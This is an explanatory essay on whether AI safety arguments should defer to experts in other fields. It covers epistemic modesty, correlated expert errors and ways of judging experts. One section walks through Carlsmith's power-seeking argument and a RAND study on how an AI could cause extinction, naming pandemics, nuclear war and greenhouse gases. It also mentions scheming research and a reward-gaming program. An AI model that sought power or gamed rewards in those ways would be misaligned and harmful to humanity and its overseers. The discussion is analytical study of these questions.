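# When AI safety reasoning should defer to experts in other fields

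## What does deferring to another field mean, and why does AI safety face the choice?

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of its arguments rely on claims from older fields, and specialists in those fields often disagree with the arguments. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, reported that his team at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, had looked for ways an AI could exterminate humanity and found that doing so would be extremely hard, though not impossible. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that the subject was "precisely our expertise" and that killing everyone would be easy for an AI that had already taken control.

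A reader who is neither a physicist nor an AI researcher may well settle such a dispute by deferring. To defer is to adopt a belief, or move towards it, because someone better placed holds it and not because of one's own assessment of the arguments. A patient who takes a doctor's word about a drug is deferring, but one who reads the clinical trials and comes to agree with the doctor is not, even though both end up believing the same thing. A person can also defer partially, by moving only some of the way towards an expert's opinion.

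The alternative to deferring is first-principles reasoning, which means building an argument from basic facts and causal models without relying on what specialists conclude. Much of the case for worrying about AI began this way. Such reasoning runs into trouble when it conflicts with an expert consensus, an answer that most specialists in a field agree on, as shown by surveys, reviews or official assessments. A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it. Someone who defers has one credence based on their own reasoning and another that takes the experts' view into account, and comparing the two is the easiest way to see how far they have deferred.

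### Two credences for one claim

Suppose Adam and Beatrice have both studied some claim. Adam thinks the arguments make it 80% likely, and Beatrice thinks they make it 40% likely. These are their own-view credences, the probabilities they would give before taking anyone else's opinion into account. Beatrice regards Adam as an epistemic peer, someone about as likely as she is to be right on the question, so she averages their credences and moves to 60%. This is her all-things-considered credence, which counts other people's opinions as evidence. Her own-view credence is still 40%, because her reading of the arguments has not changed.

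*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example of what happens when people report only the credence they hold after taking others' opinions into account. Charlie, whose own credence is 40%, hears 80% from Adam and 60% from Beatrice, and averages the three to get 60%. But Beatrice had reached her 60% by averaging her own 40% with Adam's 80%, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. The average of their three own views is about 53%. In a community of hundreds, where most people have heard most other people's conclusions, this double counting is hard to undo, and a view can look widely shared when only a few people worked it out for themselves.

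Lewis therefore recommended giving the own-view number in public and keeping the all-things-considered number mostly for private use. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, preferred being willing to state either, as long as the speaker makes clear which it is, and said that he bases his decisions on the all-things-considered one. *Independent impression* traces his term for the own view, "independent impression", to a 2008 blog discussion. The economist Robin Hanson soon afterwards raised the difficulty that a fact someone has looked up in an encyclopedia already rests on another person's word, so no sharp line separates what people have verified from what they have taken on trust. The distinction still holds as a matter of degree, and it works best when people can say roughly whose opinions moved them and how far.

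### The argument for catastrophe, link by link

Deferring to experts about AI risk is hard because the case for catastrophe is a chain of claims, and no single profession covers them all. The best-known version is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would let them do. To estimate how likely such systems were to cause a catastrophe by 2070, he gave each claim a probability, assuming all the earlier claims were true. The short labels below are from Thorstad's critique of the argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

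| Link | Claim | Carlsmith's credence | Fields it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People become able to build such systems at a bearable cost | 65% | AI research; neuroscience, for comparisons with the brain; physics, for the limits of hardware |
| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build them | 80% | Economics, in part |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look worth using | 40% | No established field |
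| Power-seeking | Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | No established field |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | Physics, chemistry and biology, for the means; economics, for the pace |
| Catastrophe | This loss wrecks humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | Moral philosophy, and no empirical science |

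Multiplied together, the six numbers give about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and he had warned from the start that the figures were unstable, with pessimistic and optimistic inputs moving the result between roughly 1% and 40%. The 65% for the first link, in particular, reflects when he made it, before ChatGPT. The structure has held up better than the figures, and it shows how much a specialist's opinion can change the result. If a biologist persuaded Carlsmith to cut the fifth link from 40% to 4%, the product would fall to about half a percent. If an economist persuaded him that the second link was certain, the product would rise only to 6.4%.

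Other versions of the argument borrow from the sciences more openly. One is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They compare how fast computer chips switch with how fast neurons fire, which is a subject for neuroscientists. They also draw on evolutionary biology, observing that humans crave ice cream although natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, and infer that training an AI to be helpful may likewise leave it with strange goals. In their story of a takeover, the AI starts a pandemic and later invents microscopic self-replicating factories, whose possibility chemists and physicists have long disputed. How fast an AI could expand its resources is partly a question about economic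 growth, for which economists have their own forecasts. Several of these are what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields.

By contrast, no mature profession has tested the middle links, which concern what far more capable AI systems would want. Computer scientists study how AI systems learn, and philosophers study rational agency, but much is still open, as Thorstad's critique shows. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so almost any capable agent will pursue it. Thorstad accepts that power is useful but denies that the conclusion follows. He points out that money would serve many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument requires AI systems to want power badly enough to accept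 humanity's permanent defeat to get it, and Thorstad finds no good argument that they would.

Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, a language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about what it would do may not match what it does. The examples on the other side are also weak. In one, a simple program rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. A person who wants to defer on these two links will find a scattered literature and no consensus.

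The chain also explains the disagreement between RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory. Vermeer and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They concluded that a nuclear war with more than 12,000 warheads would still leave survivors. An engineered pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, although a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. Deliberately releasing a few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. Physical scientists have real authority on these questions of means. The Observatory, however, was talking about an AI that already has control and can take as long as it likes. Carlsmith's fifth link is about that loss of control, which does not require anyone to die. Vermeer lists control of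 key physical systems among the things an AI would need, but his team's calculations are little help in estimating how likely an AI is to get it.

### A field that grew up partly outside universities

In most sciences, newcomers can learn what specialists think from textbooks and review articles. AI safety had few of either for most of its history. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, traces the field to Yudkowsky's founding of MIRI about 25 years ago. A few established academics took up the subject, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley. Until quite recently, most of their colleagues regarded it as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Money and computing power then drew the work further from universities, into AI companies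 and into non-profits whose donors often have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given over $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions bring people into the community and shape what they believe. The paper raises the concern that moral convictions and factual claims become mixed there, so outsiders need to understand the convictions to judge the claims.

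Critics say the field gets less scrutiny as a result. Many researchers post their findings on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where membership depends on the trust of existing members. Friends, funders and colleagues overlap in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Transformer, specialists in language processing complain that newcomers studying the inner workings of AI models "reinvent" existing methods. Other researchers have compared work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, to the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. The Transformer article relies mainly on interviews, so it is better evidence of distrust of the field than of how many errors have gone unnoticed. Carlsmith had already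 acknowledged that he discussed these questions mostly with people who shared his concern, and that he expected this to distort his judgement in ways he could not fully correct.

The field's defenders point first to speed. A quick conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, likened those three months to three years in other fields. Forum posts are free to read and draw detailed replies within days. Defenders also say that the specialists who might have scrutinized the work had often never considered its questions. A biologist, for example, can spend a career on viruses without asking what an AI would need to cause a pandemic.

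Karnofsky gave the fullest defence in *AI Timelines* in 2021, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular, but he did not think people should ignore it until hundreds of experts had formed a consensus. He argued that there might not be time to wait, and that a hypothesis nobody takes seriously never attracts the critics who could refute it. He also argued that people who always wait for consensus will miss every important problem in its early years. His organisation had paid economists to review its report on growth, and machine-learning researchers to review its report on the computing power AI might need. Some reviewers disagreed sharply, but in his view none showed that a report contradicted a settled consensus. The reviews can reassure a sceptic only so far, because Open Philanthropy commissioned them.

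People disagree about whether wider scrutiny would have helped or hurt the field's reputation. In the discussion under his essay, Lewis wrote that experts on quantum mechanics, free will or animal consciousness are usually unimpressed by the answers popular on LessWrong, although he counted AI as the community's one big success. Another participant replied that this did not match their experience of talking to physicists, but neither gave evidence beyond their own impressions.

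### Facts, forecasts and decisions

Vermeer's article contains three sorts of statement, and a reader could defer to him on one sort but not the others. Some are facts within a field, for example that the world's warheads could not irradiate all its farmland, or that certain industrial gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. People with the right training have measured or calculated these facts, and others with the same training can check them.

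He also forecasts that someone could plausibly build an AI with everything it would need to cause extinction, perhaps without meaning to. Knowing a subject and predicting its future are separate skills. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI researchers can publish papers as specialists in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the whole field. Karnofsky compared asking them when transformative AI will arrive to asking solar-energy companies to forecast climate change. Both groups know only part of what the forecast requires. He sees forecasting transformative AI as closer to predicting an election than to academic political science.

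Finally, Vermeer recommends against halting AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop any research that could lead to superintelligence. Training in physics does not cover how to weigh those benefits against that risk, so a reader could accept every figure Vermeer gives about fallout and still support the treaty.

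People can also defer on what to do while keeping their own opinion of the facts. In Aird's example, Alice and Bob trust each other's judgement but disagree about which problem is most important. If Alice has much better skills for Bob's problem, it may suit them both to work on each other's problems.

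## Why not simply believe what the experts believe?

The simplest response to a disagreement with an established field is to adopt the field's view. Lewis argued for something very close to this in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. Epistemic modesty is the view that a person's beliefs should mostly follow those of peers and experts. In Lewis's strong version, people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally able person. An outsider's opinion then has almost no weight against thousands of specialists who have spent years on a question. Lewis wrote for effective altruists and the LessWrong community, and he thought both were far too willing to overrule other fields.

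### The case for modesty

The argument starts with Adam and Beatrice, the two peers who are 80% and 40% confident in a claim. Suppose the claim is that a certain tree is an oak, and that each has heard all of the other's reasons. A bystander, Oliver, knows nothing about trees. He knows only their two figures and that they are equally reliable, so he has no reason to favour either and settles on 60%. Over 10,000 such disagreements, Oliver would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by leaning towards one of them. Lewis sees no reason for Adam to do anything else. Adam finds the shape of the leaves persuasive and Beatrice does not, but each is equally likely to be the one who is missing something, and the fact that one of the opinions is Adam's own is no evidence about the tree.

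Many people would still like to give their own view a little extra weight because they know their own reasons best. Lewis replies that this counts the view twice. Adam's 80% already reflects everything he noticed about the leaves. If he averages with Beatrice to reach 60% and then moves halfway back towards 80%, he ends at 70%, as if he had given himself three quarters of the weight. The loss of accuracy is easier to see with a quantity than with a probability. Suppose Adam and Beatrice each forecast the year of some event, and each is typically wrong by 10 years, with unrelated errors. Their plain average is typically wrong by about 7.1 years, while an average that gives Adam three quarters of the weight is typically wrong by about 7.9.

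Experts' judgement deserves more weight than a layperson's. Lewis compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and a specialist's to an atomic clock, because anyone who can read the clock learns nothing more from the sundial. His working rule is to find the group best placed to answer a question and believe whatever it converges on, or to hold no confident view if it is divided. He gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must destroy jobs. In a poll, 38 leading American economists were fairly evenly split on whether it does. They all know the introductory argument, so they presumably also know things the student does not.

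People who reject a field's consensus usually explain why its experts cannot be trusted. Lewis asks them, "How are you better?" A field's poor record of prediction helps a critic only if the critic's own record is better. Economists may have political biases, but amateur economists have them too and know less economics. Drug companies want studies that favour their products, but such studies are easier to get when the drug works. Even a critic who has discredited one group of experts may find that there is a better one, such as the able people outside universities who have thought hard about the subject. If they also disagree with the critic, discrediting the first group does little to support the critic's view.

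Someone may also have evidence that the experts have not seen. Lewis accepts that this happens, because knowledge spreads slowly, but he thinks most people who believe they have such evidence are mistaken. Specialists may already know the point and consider it too weak to discuss. His test is to show them the evidence, which is as strong as it looked if they change their minds and deserves less weight if they barely do. Until they have seen it, he thinks a person's credence should match their forecast of what the experts would believe afterwards, with a discount for people's fondness for their own arguments. He credits Pablo Stafforini with a way to run the test as a bet, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves towards the argument, and the contrarian pays if not.

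The outside reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports resemble this test. The reports would have passed if the reviewers had ended up closer to their conclusions than they began, but Karnofsky did not claim that this happened. An author who fails the test can always say the experts are biased against outsiders. Lewis calls such explanations "suspiciously self-serving", and cranks do rely on them. But experts who really did share a bias would also remain unpersuaded.

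Most philosophers who study disagreement reject Lewis's view, strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant.

### When experts share their mistakes

Part of Lewis's case is statistical. When many people guess the number of sweets in a jar, the average is usually more accurate than nearly all the individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The typical error of the average falls with the square root of the number of people, so averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third of a single guesser's, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. This holds only if the guessers' errors are unrelated. Specialists in a field learn from the same textbooks, work with the same data and read one another's papers, so some of their errors will be in the same direction and won't cancel.

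A short formula shows how much this matters. Let each of *n* estimates have a standard deviation *s*, which measures its typical error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. The variance of the average is the square of its standard deviation. To find it, add up *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², then divide by *n*²:

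variance of the average = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding experts shrinks the part divided by *n* but does not change *s*²*r*. If *r* is 0.3, even an infinitely large field is equivalent to only about 3.3 independent people (1 divided by 0.3).

Suppose an outsider makes an estimate whose errors are unrelated to the field's. The best combined estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance. If the outsider's typical error is *k* times that of a single expert, and *v* stands for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*, the outsider should get a weight of *v*/(*v* + *k*²). The table gives the results for 100 experts who are each typically wrong by 10 years.

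| Correlation between experts' errors | Typical error of their average | Number of independent experts they are worth | Weight for an outsider as accurate as one expert | Weight for an outsider with errors three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years | 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 years | 9.2 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 5.5 years | 3.3 | 23% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 2.0 | 34% | 5.3% |

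If experts' errors are uncorrelated, Lewis is right that one more opinion hardly counts. If the correlation is 0.3, an outsider as accurate as a single expert should get nearly a quarter of the weight. But most outsiders are much less accurate than a specialist, and one whose errors are three times as large should get only about 3%. It is also hard to tell which row of the table applies to a field, because experts can agree either because they are all right or because they all make the same mistake.

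The outsider's extra weight comes entirely from independence. Someone who has picked up the field's assumptions and shares its errors as much as its members do is just the 101st expert, and gets a weight of 1/101 whatever the correlation. Shared errors also reduce the weight of a group of dissenters. Suppose twenty people, each as accurate as an expert, reject a field's view, but they have all read the same few essays and their errors have a correlation of 0.7. Against 100 experts with a correlation of 0.3, the twenty together deserve a weight of about 30%, only a little more than one of them would get alone.

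Lewis himself discounts opinions that people did not reach independently. Yudkowsky recalls asking a defender of modesty why he did not believe in God, as most people do, and getting the answer "Just no". Lewis gives a better answer when he puts his own credence in God's existence at about 10% despite billions of believers, mainly because they did not form the belief independently. He gives less attention to the chance that agreement among experts in an ordinary scientific field is also one opinion counted many times.

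Averaging can also throw information away. In an example Lewis takes from the programmer Hal Finney, someone tosses two coins out of sight, then tells one person how the first landed and another how the second landed. Both hear "heads", so each puts the probability of two heads at 50%, and the average is also 50%. But once they hear each other's figures, both can be certain of two heads, because anyone told "tails" would have said zero. People with different evidence therefore need to exchange reasons as well as numbers. For an argument as long as the one for AI catastrophe, the most useful form of modesty may be one Lewis credits to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, in which people work out for themselves which claims bear on the conclusion but defer to specialists on how likely each claim is.

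### When a field has no reason to correct itself

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, argued that trust in experts should depend on their incentives. He trusts the prices of heavily traded shares completely because thousands of clever people search them for errors. Anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, and the trading corrects the price. The governors of the Bank of Japan, by contrast, earn no bonus when the economy grows, and nobody else can set the country's money supply. Traders who spot a mistake in the bank's policy cannot profit from it, because other traders have spotted it too and share prices already reflect it. Many people could therefore see the error for years without anyone correcting it.

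This gives him an answer to Lewis's question about how the critic is better. The critic may be no cleverer than the experts, but may have nothing to lose by saying that they are wrong. In the formula's terms, people who work under the same incentives tend to make the same errors, which raises the correlation and makes an outside opinion more valuable.

Yudkowsky's other main example is his wife's severe winter depression. The small lightboxes that doctors recommend had not helped her, although a stay in sunny Chile had. He found no published study of much brighter indoor light, but did not take this as a sign that it would fail. He spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs, and she largely recovered. One patient, with no comparison group, is weak evidence for the treatment, and Yudkowsky said he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. The example is a better argument for running cheap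 experiments than for distrusting doctors.

Later in the book he warned readers against finding such failures everywhere. A cynic can always tell a story about bad incentives, and will then dismiss physicists on the Higgs boson because universities are broken. He made that mistake himself when he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the Higgs, after they had ruled out 90% of its possible masses. He lost. He proposed checking what else a cynical story predicts. For example, if babies were dying of a treatable condition because their parents did not care, those parents would not drive for hours every month to buy a medicine unavailable in their own state. Some parents did make that drive.

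He also limited how often people should expect to beat the experts. The economist Robin Hanson listed these limits in *Why Be Contrarian?* (2017), his review of the book. Readers may improve substantially on their civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of work. About once a year, they may find a better solution to a problem of their own by piecing together what dissenting experts already know. They can often pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts.

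Hanson accepted the claim about personal problems, since official advice often serves the adviser. Financial advisers, for example, recommend active investing more often than they should. But he thought Yudkowsky had hardly defended the claim about picking sides, which readers would use most. Even if bad incentives explain why an official body is wrong, an amateur still has to work out which of its critics is right. To do that reliably, the amateur would have to be a better judge than the experts in the dispute, not just better than the public. Yudkowsky pointed to habits such as using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but Hanson noted that Yudkowsky offered no data to show that people with those habits choose better.

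### The Bank of Japan

The Bank of Japan was Yudkowsky's main example of picking the right side. He believed the bank had created too little money for years, costing Japan trillions of dollars in growth. He got this view from economists who blogged, above all Scott Sumner, whose logic he found sound and whose earlier predictions he found good. A friend asked how he could know, since Japan's ageing population, heavy regulation or the small share of women in work might equally explain the slump. The friend had also seen him wrongly side with a dissenter before, a writer with an unorthodox theory of obesity.

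Less than a month later, with a new governor and under pressure from a new prime minister, the bank set out to double the money supply. According to Yudkowsky, inflation-adjusted economic growth immediately rose to 2.3% after a downward trend. He admitted that he had cherry-picked the example and that it was an unfair test of modesty, because governments are most likely to try whichever of a critic's proposals is most respectable. Nobel laureates had already criticised the bank, and Lewis's rule would not have required anyone to trust it, since he advises low confidence when experts are divided.

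*Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (Barnett, 2023) later checked the figures. Apart from the fall in the global recession, Japan's real output had not been shrinking before 2013. It grew by about 2% that year, but Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2% target until 2022, apart from a brief jump in 2014 that he attributed to a rise in sales tax. He concluded that Yudkowsky had misjudged one of his two main examples of knowing better than experts. He did not conclude that creating more money had been wrong, and he had no strong disagreement with Sumner's general views.

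In a comment on the correction, Sumner said he thought the new policy had raised real output. He pointed to rising share prices and to unemployment well below its level in the last boom. The working-age population was growing more slowly, so economic growth should have slowed without the policy, and a flat trend could conceal a benefit. But he thought the figure of trillions of dollars was too high, and noted that creating money does not change real output in the long run. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Barnett roughly agreed, and thought a modest benefit over several years was plausible.

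Another reply was that the bank had never fully tried the policy. Sumner wanted enough new money to raise inflation and total spending, but inflation barely rose, so the forecast may remain untested. Barnett answered that the bank had begun a programme to greatly expand the money supply. If the old policy had done as much damage as Yudkowsky described, even a partial correction should have had a large effect.

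Rough arithmetic supports Barnett on the size of the losses. Japan produced about $5 trillion a year in 2013. If bad policy had held output 1% too low, the losses would have taken 20 years to reach $1 trillion. If it had cut growth by a percentage point every year, the losses would have passed $1 trillion in the sixth year, but then the graph should have shown growth speeding up after a real change of policy. Yudkowsky may have been right that the bank should create more money. He was wrong about what happened when it did, although the figures were public, and the mistake supported his own thesis. For judging how well an outsider can assess a field, that error matters more than whether Sumner was right.

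### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Yudkowsky had read Sumner's arguments and agreed with them. Philosophers disagree about what should happen to a person's own reasons once they accept an authority's word. Linda Zagzebski gives the strictest answer in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She holds that the fact that an authority believes a proposition p "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p and is not simply added" (quoted in Baril's review, also titled *Epistemic Authority*). Her argument starts from the trust that everyone must place in their own faculties. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires some trust in them as well. If I honestly judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing a certain person than by working the matter out myself, I should let that person's judgement replace mine.

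The main argument for replacement is about track records, and Zagzebski takes it from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, I answer 70% correctly, and our errors are unrelated. We will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the authority will be right on 27 of those. I score 90% if I always defer, but 80% if I follow my own judgement in half of our disagreements, chosen at random. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject has to predict each flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green three times in four, which makes them right only about 62% of the time.

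In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey replies that these results do not require anyone to replace their own reasons. A person who gives the authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs their own reasons will also score 90%. Someone who defers except when certain that the authority is wrong can do better. If I am right and the authority is wrong on seven questions in 100, and I can recognise two of the seven, I score 92%. To recognise them I must keep using my own evidence. Zagzebski says that a patient whose doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour would stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the advice looks absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills.

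Lackey also worries about closed communities. Someone who grew up in a cult may honestly judge that its leaders are the best guide to the truth, and replacement would then make it rational to believe whatever they say. A member who later loses faith in the leaders has little to fall back on after ignoring other evidence for years. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses from both sides and weigh the testimony with everything else. The abstract of her paper *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) is more guarded: as a general policy, people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

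Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, explained that when a person defers to an authority, their own reasons stop counting on the question where the authority is more reliable but still support their other beliefs. This limits the damage from deferring if the authority's field is narrow. Someone can defer to a chemist on whether a reaction is possible and still judge for themselves whether an AI would try to use it.

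*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes a middle position. On this view, replacing one's own judgment with an authority's makes sense when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be very reliable, but less sense when the layperson may know something the authority has missed. Jäger tells the story of Józef Bocheński, a philosopher who trained as a pilot. Bocheński carefully calculated a flight plan, but his instructor called it nonsense, gave him a different route and height, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart but had probably not looked at the calculations.

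Whether the expert has already considered the reason matters more than whether one speaks of adding or replacing. If the instructor had checked the calculations and weighed them correctly, Bocheński would have counted them twice by adding them to the instructor's verdict. If not, they were new evidence, which he would have lost by setting them aside. A layperson can usually find out by asking, which is Lewis's test for private evidence again. This works better with Lackey's adviser, who has to answer questions, than with an authority whose word is final. Asking is also one way to judge an expert's reliability, for which the philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed criteria.

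### What a community loses when everyone defers

Deference can make each member of a group more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose 100 researchers forecast a date, each with a typical error of 10 years, and their errors are unrelated. Their average will typically be wrong by 1 year. Now suppose each of them moves halfway towards the opinion of one admired figure, who is no more accurate than they are. Each researcher's typical error falls to about 7 years. But because half of everyone's answer now comes from the same person, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and the group's average is typically wrong by 5 years. An outsider who surveyed them would find more agreement than before, even though their average had become much less accurate.

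Lewis thought something like this had happened among effective altruists and rationalists. He wrote that they told the world to think for itself while deferring almost slavishly to a few thought leaders of their own. He based this on his own impressions rather than a survey, but the pattern is worth checking for when many people in AI safety give similar probabilities. It would be easier to spot if people publicly stated the credences they reach before deferring to anyone, as he recommends.

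A community that only defers will also stop learning. Lewis compares its members to investors in index funds, who hold the whole market and rely on other people to work out what each share is worth. If everyone invested that way, prices would no longer reflect what shares are worth. Likewise, somebody has to study the question directly, build models and risk being wrong, or no one will find out where the experts are mistaken.

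Lewis's model for such a person is Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan. Sumner says he argues for his own theory because the profession needs people who reach conclusions independently of the consensus, and he calls this his "worker ant" role. But he also says that if he and economists like him were dictators, they should carry out the consensus policy rather than their own, because from a distance he sees no objective reason to prefer his view to that of a rival such as Paul Krugman.

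Few people may be able to work like this, because spending a career on an idea one expects to be wrong is discouraging. Lewis suspects that the best researchers often need to be overconfident, and he suggests that eccentric people search for new ideas while more sober people judge them. Hanson would let the searchers be overconfident only on or near the topic where they hope to make an advance. He thinks they should doubt themselves as much as anyone else on other topics, but he wonders whether people can keep the two habits separate.

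## How can an outsider tell which experts are reliable?

Deferring to experts makes people more accurate only if they pick the right ones. This is hardest when two experts contradict each other and the listener knows too little about the subject to judge between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem and compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each eyewitness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman listed five sources of similar evidence about experts: how they perform in argument, how many other experts agree with them, how people who assess experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

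### What an outsider can check

Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because they cannot check most of its premises. They can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered, which Goldman takes as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. But this sign is easy to fake. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that a coach can train a witness to respond confidently to every objection without having a real answer to any. Written exchanges are a little safer than live debates, because readers have time to check whether a reply addresses the objection.

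Degrees, licences, posts and prizes show what other experts think of someone. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement among experts, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. If a whole field is mistaken about something, its credentials won't reveal the mistake. Credentials also rarely help an outsider decide whom to believe in a lasting dispute, because both sides usually have them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, but LeCun rejects the other two's warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

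Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Lewis noted that some of the gap in such studies may come from drugs that really work. Guerrero adds that nearly every expert has some interest to declare if reputation and influence count as well as money. In disputes about AI, company researchers may own shares in their employers, and many safety researchers rely on donors who already believe the danger is serious. These interests are a reason to trust both groups less, but they do not show which is right.

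Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people do not. Luck is unlikely to explain a success when there were many ways to fail, as there were when engineers first landed a spacecraft on the Moon. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

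Most experts have no such record that the public can find and understand. Guerrero suggests also looking at an expert's record of honesty, which an outsider can partly check. For example, an outsider may be able to find out whether an expert misquotes opponents, refuses to share data, or keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without replying to the refutation. An expert with a clean record can still be wrong, but a bad record is a good reason to consult someone else.

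Even a complete and public track record can mislead if it is short. Huang's *Track Records* simulated a community of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tossed the coin once per round, and everyone could see how well everyone else had predicted past tosses. When the scientists also moved towards the opinions of those with the best records, the community was less accurate on average than when they used only their own tosses, and the link between being trusted and being right was much weaker. Some scientists had good records early on by luck, others copied them, and soon everyone's opinions were so alike that further tosses could hardly separate the skilled from the lucky. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 rounds before consulting anyone. Real research is much more varied than tossing a coin, but someone who has made only a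 few correct predictions about AI also has a short record, which could reflect luck.

### When a second opinion adds nothing

A novice can learn little from counting the experts on each side without knowing why they agree. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then learns that an expert, X, believes it. Experts like X believe such claims 80% of the time when they are true and 20% when they are false. By Bayes' rule, the novice should multiply the odds by 80/20, or 4, which raises them from 1:1 to 4:1, a credence of 80%.

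The novice then learns that a second expert, Y, also believes the claim. The odds now change by this factor:

(chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

| How Y reached the same opinion | Chance of agreeing if X is right | Chance of agreeing if X is wrong | Factor | Novice's new credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies X | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
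| Copies X 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| Checks X's reasoning and catches some mistakes | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Investigates separately and is as reliable as X | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Goldman calls someone like the Y of the top two rows a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. A thousand such people add no more evidence than one, just as a guru's opinion gains no support from followers who believe whatever the guru believes. Y can disagree with X often and still add nothing, as the 40% case shows. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Non-discriminating reflection is the extreme case of the correlated errors that make a large field worth only a few independent people. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he assumes that creationists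 depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement.

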